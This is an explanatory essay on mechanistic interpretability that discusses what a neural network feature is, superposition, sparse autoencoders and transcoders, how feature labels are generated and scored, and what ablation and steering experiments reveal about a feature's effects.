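# What Understanding a Single Neural Network Feature Requires

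## What is a feature, and what can be claimed about one?

A feature is a unit of analysis inside a neural network that seems to correspond to one property of what the network is processing, such as a text being in French or a photograph containing a dog. Research on features belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network computes its outputs. Engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, so researchers have to find its internal parts and then work out what each one does. Since 2023, they have extracted millions of candidate features from large language models. For many of these, they can name the inputs that activate the feature, and they can alter the model's behaviour by turning the feature up or down.

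### Neurons, activations and directions

A neural network is a calculation done in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A neuron is one built-in unit of a layer. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. One common choice, ReLU, leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation. Training fixes the weights, but the activation varies with the network's input.

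Most of the language models that researchers study in this way are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries forward a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write one layer as two additions to that stream, leaving out some rescaling:

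h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn is the attention block, which brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token's numbers separately. It multiplies them by a matrix of weights to get a longer list, applies the nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the stream's length. The "neurons" of a language model are usually the entries of that longer list.

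A layer with 512 neurons produces 512 activations at a time. These can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space, called the activation space. A direction in this space is a fixed weighted combination of neurons. With only two neurons, the direction (0.6, 0.8) weights the first by 0.6 and the second by 0.8, and the direction (1, 0) is the first neuron alone. To measure how far an activation of (3, 4) points along (0.6, 0.8), we multiply entry by entry and add: 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.

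Whether neurons are special directions depends on the part of the network. In the middle of an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives the neuron axes a distinct role in the computation. Barez and colleagues explain that the residual stream has no such operation, so a meaningful direction there may point anywhere.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

In the simplest arrangement, each neuron would respond to one property. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which each neuron is active only when a particular visual feature is present, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. Some real neurons come close, but many do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.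 It also identifies a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page.

Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. If every neuron stood for one concept, one could hope to work out the network's algorithm by examining each neuron in turn. The Alignment Forum essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* names polysemantic neurons as one of the obstacles to this plan. Neurons whose activations show no meaningful pattern are another.

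Elhage and colleagues proposed superposition as the explanation in 2022. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. To study this, they trained small ReLU networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen. One of these networks had to fit five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports that when the features were sparse, meaning that each was absent from most inputs, the networks could represent more of them than a purely linear scheme allows. The overlap causes interference, because a reading taken along one direction also picks up whatever is present along overlapping directions, and a nonlinear step has to filter this out.

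*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Two features, f₁ and f₂, have to share a single number h. Each has the value 1 on a fraction p of inputs and 0 on the rest, independently of the other. If h = f₁ − f₂, a value of 1 means that only f₁ is present, a value of −1 means that only f₂ is, and ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) recover the two features. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and leave h at 0, as if neither were. With p at 1 in 100, that happens on 1 input in 10,000. Storing f₁ perfectly and always reporting f₂ as absent would be wrong on 1 input in 100, so sharing h produces far fewer errors when the features are rare. Sharing depends on the nonlinear ReLU, because the best linear readout of h leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

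Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition. If two features each lie on their own neuron, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. But the directions are still at right angles, and the two features still occupy two dimensions. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition in terms of feature directions, not neurons. The directions must overlap, and some decoder must still be able to recover the features' values.

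Bricken and colleagues found that polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. They got them in networks where only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules superposition out. They explain this with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, each followed by a different next word. If the neuron responds only to A, the model's average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it responds to either A or B, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7, so the model predicts better when the neuron combines two features than when it isolates one.

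Superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress. In October 2026, researchers were disputing whether most neurons lack a single describable function.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features are directions that need not line up with neurons, researchers need a way to find them. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to study. Bricken and colleagues applied it to a language model with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. They collected activations at 8 billion data points, trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features, and closely examined the 4,096 features of one SAE.

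For each activation x, the SAE first computes one number per feature:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

The encoder subtracts a fixed list of numbers b from x and compares the result with each row of the weight matrix W, multiplying and adding as before. It then adds a constant from c, one per feature, which acts as a threshold when it is negative. ReLU sets anything below the threshold to zero. The result, fᵢ, is the activation of feature i. On a typical input, most of the fᵢ are zero.

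The decoder then tries to rebuild x from these numbers. Each feature i has a direction dᵢ of length 1, and the reconstruction is a weighted sum:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts W, b, c and all the directions together to make the following loss small, on average over the collected activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between x and x̂. The second is the sparsity penalty, and the researchers choose its weight, λ.

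Without the penalty, the problem would have no unique solution, because an SAE normally has far more directions than the activation space has dimensions. For example, if x = (3, 4), b is zero, and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), then x equals both 3(1, 0) + 4(0, 1) and 5(0.6, 0.8). Both reconstructions are exact, so their error terms are equal. The feature activations add up to 7 in the first and 5 in the second, so the penalty gives the second a lower loss.

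The directions must have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without any gain in sparsity. For example, if training stretched (0.6, 0.8) to (1.2, 1.6), an activation of 2.5 would give the same reconstruction as 5 did before, at half the penalty. Even with the length fixed, the penalty makes activations too small. If the SAE uses only (0.6, 0.8), with an activation of f, the loss on this input is (5 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 5 − λ/2. For λ = 1, the best activation is therefore 4.5, although the true value is 5. Researchers call this shrinkage, and later designs reduce or avoid it, for example by keeping only the k largest activations on each input.

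A real SAE has to learn its directions. It would learn (0.6, 0.8) only if activations close to that direction occurred often enough in the data for including it to reduce the loss. The loss does not depend on what the network later does with x. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because a feature can then be tested by its effects on the output, which were not used in training the SAE. They left open whether a network is really built from such features or whether the features are a convenient way for people to describe it, and doubts on this question have since grown.

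A transcoder has almost the same formula as an SAE but a different target. An SAE is trained to reconstruct the activation it receives, while a transcoder is trained to predict the output of a component, usually an MLP, from that component's input. If the MLP turns (3, 4) into (0, 2), an SAE trained on the MLP's input is scored on how closely it returns (3, 4), and a transcoder on how closely it returns (0, 2). An SAE feature therefore describes part of an activation, while a transcoder feature describes part of the mapping from one activation to the next, which makes transcoders convenient for tracing how one feature leads to another. But a transcoder is a substitute for the MLP, and it can produce the right output by a calculation that the MLP does not perform.

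The goal of this kind of tracing is to find a circuit, which Barez and colleagues define as a part of the network's computational graph that contributes to a particular behaviour. Its nodes are components or features, and its edges are the connections that carry information between them.

### Three ideas of what a feature is

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers have called features: single neurons, directions, the entries in a sparse autoencoder's learned set (the dominant use at present) and the components of circuits. The paper treats this as real disagreement about the level at which to analyse a network. These uses reflect three ideas of what a feature is.

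One idea is that a feature is a property of the input. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines it as a pattern in the input data, often a highly nonlinear one, that a particular layer encodes. The paper distinguishes this pattern from the feature vector, which is the direction that encodes it, and from the feature activation, which measures how strongly the pattern is present. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah found such definitions hard to get right. If the property must be one that people can put into words, the definition excludes any feature for which people have no concept. If any function of the input counts, a detector of "cars and cats" is as good a feature as a detector of cars, though the car detector seems to track something in the world and the other looks like an arbitrary mixture. Olah preferred to say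 that features are the independent units into which a network's representation can be decomposed, though he admitted that this was fuzzier.

Bricken and colleagues use "feature" to mean a direction in activation space. This definition fits the tools best, because anyone with access to the network can measure a direction, add to it or remove it. Barez and colleagues don't require a feature to be a straight-line direction, since there is good evidence that some representations are not. They do require that the feature's activation predict the presence of a concept and causally affect how the concept shows in the model's behaviour. They also warn that, although researchers have found a direction that pushes a chatbot towards or away from refusing certain requests, it may not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

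The most demanding idea is that a feature is a step in the network's own computation, like a variable in a computer program. Olah compares finding features to reverse engineering a compiled program, where memory locations have no names and the reader has to work out what each one holds. The reader can't interpret a line such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y are, which ultimately depends on how other operations in the program use them. The comparison is limited because nobody chose a trained network's variables the way a programmer chooses a program's, and there may be no single correct list of them to recover.

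The same activation can contain a feature under some of these ideas but not others. In the two-neuron example, suppose the first neuron's activation rises with how French a text is and the second's with how much it is about the past. Suppose the next layer uses the two numbers separately, one to choose vocabulary and the other to choose verb endings. "French narrative in the past tense" is then a property of the input, and the direction (0.6, 0.8) tracks it. An SAE might well select that direction, but no step in the network's calculation corresponds to the property.

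So how we define a feature partly determines what we need to know to understand one. A good description of the inputs that activate a feature is most of what we need if we think of features as properties of the input, but only a start if we think of them as steps in a computation.

### Four claims about one feature

When researchers say that they understand a feature, they may be making any of four claims.

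1. They know what activates it. They can describe the inputs on which the feature is active, usually in a short label that a person or a language model has written.
2. They know what it changes in the output. They have set its activation to zero (ablation) or raised it (steering) and can say how the network's behaviour shifts.
3. They know how other parts of the network compute it and use it. They can say which earlier parts raise or lower its activation and which later parts respond to it, which is a claim about a circuit.
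4. They know what role it plays over all inputs. They can state what the feature contributes wherever it is active, strongly or weakly and in whatever company, including on inputs that nobody has tried.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues wrote that a useful decomposition should let us know the conditions under which each feature is active and its downstream effects, and that the two should agree. They did not require a full account of the connections, because they saw the decomposition as a starting point for working out circuits. Shi and colleagues grade claims more finely, on six levels. The lowest is that some decoder can extract the information from the activations, and the highest is that the account predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. They add that meeting one level does not always imply meeting the one below. For example, a feature's value can be readable even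 if nobody has identified the direction that carries it.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, October 2026), a survey of 138 studies, uses sentiment to show how easily three claims about a feature can be confused. The feature may predict whether a text is favourable or unfavourable, researchers may be able to steer the sentiment of the model's output with it, or the model's own decision about sentiment may pass through it. The feature could be called a "sentiment feature" in all three cases, but each claim needs a different test.

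Testing prediction means checking whether the feature's activation separates favourable from unfavourable texts that were not used to select it, and whether it does so better than an ordinary classifier with access to the full activations. Testing steering means raising the feature's activation, measuring the change in the output and any damage to other abilities, and comparing the result with simpler ways of pushing the model in the same direction. Neither test shows how the model determines a review's sentiment without intervention. For that, Lamsiyah and colleagues ask for inputs that differ in sentiment and as little else as possible, a correction that keeps the SAE's reconstruction error from being mistaken for an effect of the feature, and checks for other routes to the same answer.

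They use a small calculation, based on an argument that Makelov and colleagues published in 2024, to show that an intervention can succeed without using the route the model normally takes. An internal state has three numbers, and the output is the sum of the last two. On a favourable review the state is (2, 0, 1) and the output is 1. On a neutral one the state is (0, 0, 0) and the output is 0. (The reviews are added here for illustration; the arithmetic is theirs.) The first number distinguishes the two reviews, but nothing later in the network uses it. The middle number could affect the output but is zero on both reviews. The last number produces the difference in output. We can then take the direction that mixes the first two numbers equally and copy the favourable review's value along it into the neutral review's state. The state becomes (1, 1, 0) and the output becomes 1, as if the copied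 direction carried the model's judgement. This direction tracks sentiment and controls the output, but the last number, through which the favourable review normally produces its output, is still 0.

A steering effect can also depend heavily on the setting, which matters for any claim about all inputs. Lamsiyah and colleagues report an experiment by Li and colleagues (2026) on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The researchers amplified a circuit of sentiment features while the model classified film reviews. On a standard accuracy measure with a maximum of 100, the score rose from 45.3 to 82.5 under one wording of the prompt and from 86.4 to 89.4 under another. The second prompt left less room for improvement, which may explain part of the difference, though the data are not enough to tell. Either way, someone who tested only one of the prompts would have reached a very different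 estimate of what the features contribute than someone who tested only the other.

Most published work on single features supports a claim about what activates them or what they change in the output, and often both. If both claims are true and well tested for some feature, do the researchers understand it, or must they also know how it relates to the rest of the network? If they must, how much of the network does that include?

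## What do the inputs that activate a feature show?

Most work on a feature starts with the inputs that activate it. Researchers run a large collection of text through the model, record the feature's activation on every token, and pull out the passages with the highest activations. If nearly all of these passages mention bridges, "bridges" is the obvious label. The label is then a hypothesis about when the feature activates on all other text, most of which nobody looked at when choosing it.

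### How researchers make and score labels

People used to write labels by hand, which is too slow for a network with hundreds of thousands of neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 instead. For each neuron, GPT-4 read text excerpts with the neuron's activation written next to each token and wrote a short explanation. It then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of new text. The explanation's score measured how closely these predictions tracked the real activations, with 1 for a perfect match.

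OpenAI published labels and scores for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. The vast majority of labels scored poorly. More than 1,000, or about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, but even a score that high meant only that the label accounted for most of what the neuron did when strongly active.

Some of the 99.7% of neurons may still have had a describable function, because GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and scores rose when it looked for counterexamples and revised its first attempt. Other neurons may have been polysemantic or tracked something for which people have no word. The scores could not distinguish a bad label from a neuron that no short label fits. The neuron audits of 2026 have reopened the question with better tools.

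Scoring also had to become cheaper, because one SAE can have millions of features. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, labelled features on that scale and proposed new ways to evaluate the labels. In a test now called detection, a judge (another language model) reads the label and a passage, then says whether the feature is active in the passage. The score is based on how often the judge is right. This requires only one answer per passage instead of a predicted number for every token. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features with its automated pipeline would cost $1,300 or $8,500, depending on the language model used, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

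The newest systems use an agent, a language model that can run its own experiments. It proposes a label, writes texts to test it, checks the feature's activations on those texts, and revises the label if the test fails. This takes far more compute per feature than detection, but it can expose errors that detection misses.

### Specificity and sensitivity

A label can be wrong in two ways. The feature may activate where the labelled property is absent, or stay inactive where the property is present. Specificity is the share of the feature's activations on which the property is present, and sensitivity is the share of cases of the property on which the feature activates. (Statisticians call these precision and recall, and in medical testing "specificity" means something else.)

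Suppose a text of a million tokens contains 3,000 mentions of bridges. A feature labelled "bridges" is active on 1,000 tokens, and 900 of those are bridge mentions. Its specificity is 900/1,000, or 90%, and its sensitivity is 900/3,000, or 30%. Someone who reads only the passages that activate the feature will find the label convincing, because they never see the 2,100 bridge mentions that the feature missed.

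A detection test can also miss the bridge mentions on which the feature is inactive. If the test uses equal numbers of active tokens and randomly chosen inactive tokens, a judge that recognises every bridge is right on 90% of the active tokens. It is right on 99.8% of the inactive tokens, because only 2,100 of the 999,000 are bridge mentions. The average is about 95%, an excellent score even though the feature is inactive on seven out of ten bridge mentions.

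The same test can favour a label that is too broad. Suppose "large structures" covers 950 of the 1,000 active tokens and 1% of the inactive ones. A judge using this label would be right on 95% of the active tokens and 99% of the inactive ones, for an average of 97%. "Large structures" would score higher than "bridges", although the feature is active on only about 9% of the mentions of large structures.

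Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, set a stricter test for the GPT-2 XL labels. They read each label as a claim that the neuron activates on all and only the strings that refer to a certain concept, which requires 100% sensitivity (all) and 100% specificity (only). Even the labels GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates. These results are compatible with the original scores, which measure something different, since a label can predict a neuron's strongest activations well and still fail to account for all of them.

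### Features that miss cases of their own label

Low sensitivity may come from the label or from the feature. If the feature in the example responds specifically to suspension bridges, a better label would remove most of the misses, but no label would do so if the feature fails to activate on some bridges for no reason that anyone can find.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without writing labels for them. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, 15 short excerpts that activate the feature and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity was the share of new texts that activated it. In early trials they also gave the model an automatically generated label, but the resulting texts activated the feature less often, apparently because some labels were too general.

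The method was applied to an SAE with about a million features, trained on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Most features did well. Among 1,347 features whose labels had scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. So about 6% of the features that looked well understood failed to activate on at least half of the texts where a reader would expect them to.

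To check whether the generated texts resembled the activating examples, people rated texts without knowing where they came from. They judged 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its activating examples, compared with 83% of real activating examples. The check was small, with 62 generated texts, but it makes bad test texts an unlikely explanation for most of the failures.

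The 6% may well be too low for SAE features in general, because the features Tian and colleagues kept are probably simpler than average. They started with 10,000 features and kept 2,061, dropping those that were rarely active and those that often stopped activating when they cut away the surrounding text.

Sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. The sparsity penalty used in training is one known cause of low sensitivity. If a narrow "algebra" feature is already active, leaving the broader "mathematics" feature inactive lowers the penalty. The "mathematics" feature then fails to activate on inputs that narrower features cover, and a reader can't detect these gaps from its strongest examples.

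### Labels that fit many features

A label can accurately describe a feature without distinguishing it from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted how often this happens in a public set of 722 SAE features from two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. Experts had hand-written only 235 different labels for these features, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features.

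McCann measured the loss in bits, where one bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Identifying one of 722 features takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits. The label provides 6.65 bits on average. The remaining 2.85 bits represent as much uncertainty as choosing among about seven equally likely features.

The features that share a label are distinct, but many are clearly related. According to the experts' notes, some "plural nouns" features are active mainly in algebra, some in scientific writing and some in several languages. For 39 of the 70 features with notes, the experts included a qualification such as "mostly" or "except". So the labels often left out some of what the experts knew about the features.

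It is hard to tell how far the 82% would carry over to other sets of features. Many of the most common labels in this set concern singular and plural grammar, and a more varied sample would probably have fewer repeats. But McCann counted only identically worded labels as repeats, so "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) counted as different. McCann expects machine-written labels to repeat at least as often but did not test any. Some repeats may be harmless, since a network may represent the same property in several layers.

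Detection tests cannot reveal this problem because they examine one feature at a time. If two features have the same label and are active on the same test passages, they get the same score, even if they differ elsewhere. An explanation of behaviour such as "the model uses its plural-noun feature here" could therefore refer to any of 101 features, some of which may have quite different effects.

### Strong and weak activations

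Labels usually come from a feature's strongest activations, which can be a small and unrepresentative share of all its activations. For example, a feature might be active on 10,000 tokens. On the 500 strongest, its activation averages 8, and every token is part of a bridge mention. On the other 9,500, it averages 1, and only 30% are bridge mentions. A person or model that sees only the top 20 examples would label the feature "bridges" and find no exceptions, even though only 33.5% of the 10,000 tokens are bridge mentions.

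The weak activations also count towards the SAE's reconstructions, and many small values can add up to more than a few large ones. In this example, the strong activations add up to 500 × 8 = 4,000 and the weak ones to 9,500. So about 70% of the feature's total contribution to the reconstructions comes from activations that the label mostly fails to describe.

Such a pattern has two possible explanations. One is interference from another feature whose direction overlaps with the bridge feature's. If the overlap is 0.1 and the other feature has an activation of 10, it would add 1 to the bridge feature's activation. The weak activations would then be noise, and "bridges" would be a good label for activations above some threshold. The other explanation is that the feature responds to something broader, such as any structure that spans a gap, and bridges are its clearest case. The label would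 then be wrong at every activation strength, even though it describes all the top examples.

Reading examples from the whole range of activations helps to choose between these explanations. Interference is more likely if the weak examples are unrelated to each other, and the broader reading is more likely if they are arches, tunnels and ferries. No collection of inputs can show whether later parts of the network respond to the weak activations.

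The scores described so far give little information about weak activations. OpenAI's score mainly reflected strong activations, and Tian and colleagues counted only whether a feature was active, not how strongly. For most labelled features, the label is therefore best read as a description of what activates the feature strongly.

### Properties that occur together

The choice of dataset can also mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the text that most strongly activated a single neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google, could suggest one simple concept in one dataset and a different concept in another. A researcher who used only one of the datasets would have missed the other concept. They attributed this partly to common text datasets, each of which covers only a small part of the sentences possible in English.

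A larger and more varied collection reduces this risk but does not remove it, because some properties almost always occur together. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss features that researchers have labelled "reasoning" features. Passages of reasoning contain many words like "therefore", so a feature that responds only to such words would look like it detects reasoning.

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 passages of reasoning, 980 of which include these cue words, and 20 passages without reasoning that also include them. A feature that responds only to the words is active on 1,000 passages, 980 of which contain reasoning. Under the label "reasoning", it has a specificity of 98% and a sensitivity of 98%. It would easily pass any of the tests above, and so would a feature that responds to reasoning itself but misses 2% of it. Adding more text of the same kind would not help much to distinguish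 the two features, because the labels "reasoning" and "cue words" disagree on only 40 passages in the set.

Researchers can test the two labels separately by putting the cue words into passages with no reasoning and rewriting passages of reasoning without the cue words. If the feature responds only to the cue words, the label "cue words" would correctly predict its response to every one of these passages, and "reasoning" would predict none correctly. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that tests of this kind, by Ma and colleagues in 2026, can challenge a label that refers to abstract reasoning.

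The label determines what such a test should hold fixed. A feature labelled as grammatical should stay active when the words change but the grammar stays the same, while a feature labelled as responding to particular words need not. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues similarly wrote that a good description of a feature should remain accurate on synthetic examples and on text unlike the training data.

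Adversarial tests look for the inputs on which a label is most likely to fail. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Li, Srinivas and colleagues searched for single-token changes that would switch an SAE feature on or off. In Gemma-2-9B, they succeeded for more than 60% of the selected features, and for about 90% when the aim was to switch an active feature off.

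The model itself seemed to lose little of the information. Simple classifiers using its full activations could still detect properties such as whether a request was harmful. The share of cases they missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points across the models and datasets tested. So the altered text still had the property and the model still represented it, but the selected features no longer tracked it reliably.

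Replacing a word with a synonym, however, switched none of the selected features, though it changed about 30% of the set of most active features. This suggests that an individual label can be fairly reliable on ordinary text but still fail when someone deliberately tries to break it. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the feature as an alarm, though it matters little to a researcher exploring what a model has learned.

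### What better labels can and cannot add

If a label passes a test on unseen text, we can predict that the feature will be active on similar text roughly where the labelled property is present, with about the error rates measured in the test. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly consider support for a description weak if it comes only from chosen activating examples, and moderate if the description predicts activation on unseen positive and negative examples. Stronger support requires counterexamples, near-misses on which the feature should stay inactive, and proof that the description separates the feature from similar ones.

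Defenders of labelling can fairly reply that most of the failures above are failures of early labels and easy tests. A label that is too broad can be narrowed, and a test that is too easy can be made harder. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent that does both. From each proposed label, a language model writes one set of texts that should activate the feature and another set of near-misses that should not. The input score combines the share of the first set that activates the feature, A, with the share of the second that does not, B:

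score = 2AB / (A + B)

This formula is the harmonic mean, which gives a lower score than the ordinary average when a label does well on only one side. With A at 0.9 and B at 0.5, the average is 0.7 but the score is 0.64. If nothing in the second set is correctly rejected, the score is zero, however well the label covers the first.

On 100 features from Gemma-2-2B, the agent scored 91.4%, against 78.3% for SAGE, an earlier agent. Its first labels, based on existing collections of activating examples, scored 82.1%, so much of the gain came from revising them. The agent revises its labels using the same score that the comparison uses to judge them, which may inflate its result. The quality of the near-misses also depends on how well the language model identifies what could be confused with the label. If the model doesn't identify "therefore" as the possible real trigger, the test will not include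 the texts needed to check for it.

McCann has proposed a contrastive test for labels that fit many features. The test compares a feature with the eight others whose activations most resemble its own, pairing a text that activates only the feature with one that activates only the neighbour. The judge reads the feature's label and rates how likely each text is to activate the feature, and the label scores when the text that does so gets the higher rating. Suppose one feature is active on plural nouns only in algebra, and its neighbour is active on them everywhere else. The label "plural nouns" would do no better than chance, at 0.5, while "plural nouns in algebra" could come close to 1. McCann has not yet run the test on real labels, and estimates that it would cost about 32 times as much as detection.

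The better methods need so much computation that they are hard to apply to whole dictionaries of features. The agent built by Liu and colleagues used about 758,000 tokens of language-model text per feature to label both inputs and outputs. At that rate, the 1.5 million GPT-2 features in EleutherAI's estimate would take more than a trillion tokens. That much computation per feature is reasonable for the few that matter to a particular investigation. For the rest, researchers will probably keep relying on labels that take less computation to produce, although some of these labels' scores are no lower for networks with random weights.

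Even a label with perfect specificity and sensitivity at every activation strength would not show what the feature does. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might cause later layers to capitalize the next word, or it might add one to a count of sentences. It would activate on the same inputs in either case, so no test of the label could distinguish these functions. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) make the same objection to SAE labels in general. They argue that a description of the contexts in which a feature appears cannot specify how suppressing the feature would change the model's computation. To find that out, researchers have to change the feature's activation and watch the output.

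## What do a feature's effects on the output show?

Neuroscientists faced a similar problem with the visual cortex. Many neurons there respond best to bars and edges, and neuroscientists generally assumed that these neurons detect the boundaries of objects. Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, showed that the same responses could serve another purpose. They trained a small artificial network to work out the curvature of a surface from its shading, and its internal units came to respond much as the cortical neurons do.

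An earlier account of this work, Sejnowski and Lehky (1987), in *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, describes the network in detail. It had 122 input units, 24 output units and 27 hidden units in between. The training set consisted of 2,000 images of smoothly curved surfaces, without any sharp boundaries. Most of the hidden units still developed receptive fields like those of edge detectors. (A unit's receptive field is the pattern of input that activates it.)

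The hidden units' functions became clear only from their connections to the output layer. Some hidden units mainly affected output units that stood for the direction in which the surface curved most, while others mainly affected those that stood for whether it was convex or concave. Sejnowski and Lehky called the pattern of a unit's outgoing connections its projective field. They could interpret it easily because they had chosen what each output unit stood for and the hidden units connected directly to the output layer. Even so, they suspected that some units conveyed information only in combination with others.

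In a language model, a feature may be dozens of layers away from the output. Researchers measure the feature's effects by calculating its direct effect from the weights, ablating it, or steering with it.

### Direct effects, ablation and steering

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A token's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its score. Adding 2 to one token's score therefore multiplies its odds against any unaffected token by e², or about 7.4.

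To get the scores, the model takes the dot product of the final residual stream and an output vector for each token, multiplying and adding as before. A feature with direction d and activation f therefore makes this direct contribution to the score of a token with output vector u:

direct effect = f × (d · u)

Suppose a feature is active on text about cats, and its direction has a dot product of 0.5 with the output vector for "cute". At an activation of 4, the feature adds 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the score for "cute". If the feature doesn't affect the score for "small", and "cute" would be a tenth as likely as "small" without the feature, then "cute" is about three quarters as likely as "small" with it. This calculation ignores a normalisation step just before the output and the feature's effects through later layers.

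The direct effect takes little compute to calculate because it requires no text. Liu and Deng calculated it for SAE features throughout three models. They counted a feature as coherent if the ten tokens it promoted most were similar in spelling and in the model's own representation, and if its influence was concentrated on a few tokens. On average, about 24% of features per layer met these criteria in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from almost zero in the first layers to more than half in the last. The percentages depend on the thresholds Liu and Deng chose, but the trend across layers was fairly stable when they changed them.

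A feature that fails this test may still matter. For example, it could change which earlier words the model attends to without itself promoting any recognisable group of tokens.

Ablation also measures these indirect effects. Researchers set the feature to zero, let the later layers recompute, and compare the resulting scores with those from the normal run. If the cat feature directly adds 2 to the score for "cute" and a later part of the network responds to the feature by adding another 1, ablating the feature lowers the score by 3.

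To check their calculations, Liu and Deng ablated 100 coherent features per layer, each on the text that activated it most. For each one, they also ablated a comparison feature that was active at the same position but had failed the coherence test. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, the coherent feature had the larger effect on the token score they were measuring. The median changes were 0.8 to 7.1 for coherent features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the others. The calculation therefore predicts real effects when a feature is strongly active, but it is still unclear what the feature does when it is weakly active.

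With SAE features, researchers also have to separate the feature's effect from that of the SAE's reconstruction error. Suppose "cute" has a score of 6 in the normal run, 5.5 when the SAE's full reconstruction replaces the original activation, and 3.5 when the feature is also removed from the reconstruction. The feature's effect is 5.5 − 3.5 = 2, and the remaining drop of 0.5 comes from the reconstruction error. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) compares two reconstructions for this reason.

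A good ablation experiment also needs a control, because removing almost anything can damage a network. In one of Hoang and colleagues' tasks, the prompt gave each of several groups of words an arbitrary label. For example, the label for "produce" and "smell" was "find". The model then had to give the right label for a new list containing one of the groups. On examples that the intact model got right, ablating nine selected features together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating nine other features with similar activation frequency and strength left accuracy at 93.6% on average. So the selected features together contributed something specific to the task, though some may have contributed little individually.

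The best-known steering experiment used a feature that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) recount in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that the feature was active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on images of the bridge. When asked about its physical form, the model normally replied that it had none. When the researchers held the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge and described its orange colour and its cables. It also steered conversations on other topics back to the bridge.

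Ablation shows what a feature contributed to the output on a given input, so it can't show anything on inputs where the feature is inactive. Steering shows what the feature can cause, including on inputs where it normally has no effect.

### Labels based on outputs

A feature with a projective field can have an output label as well as an input label. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing automated interpretability with output-centric feature descriptions*, generated labels from the tokens that a feature promotes. They found these tokens either through the feature's direct effect on the output or by amplifying the feature and recording which tokens became more likely. These labels described the feature's effects better than labels based on activating inputs did. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence did best on tests of both inputs and outputs.

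A combined label can still be ambiguous. "Cats and affection" could describe a feature that is active on cats and promotes affectionate words, or one that is active on affectionate words and promotes "cat".

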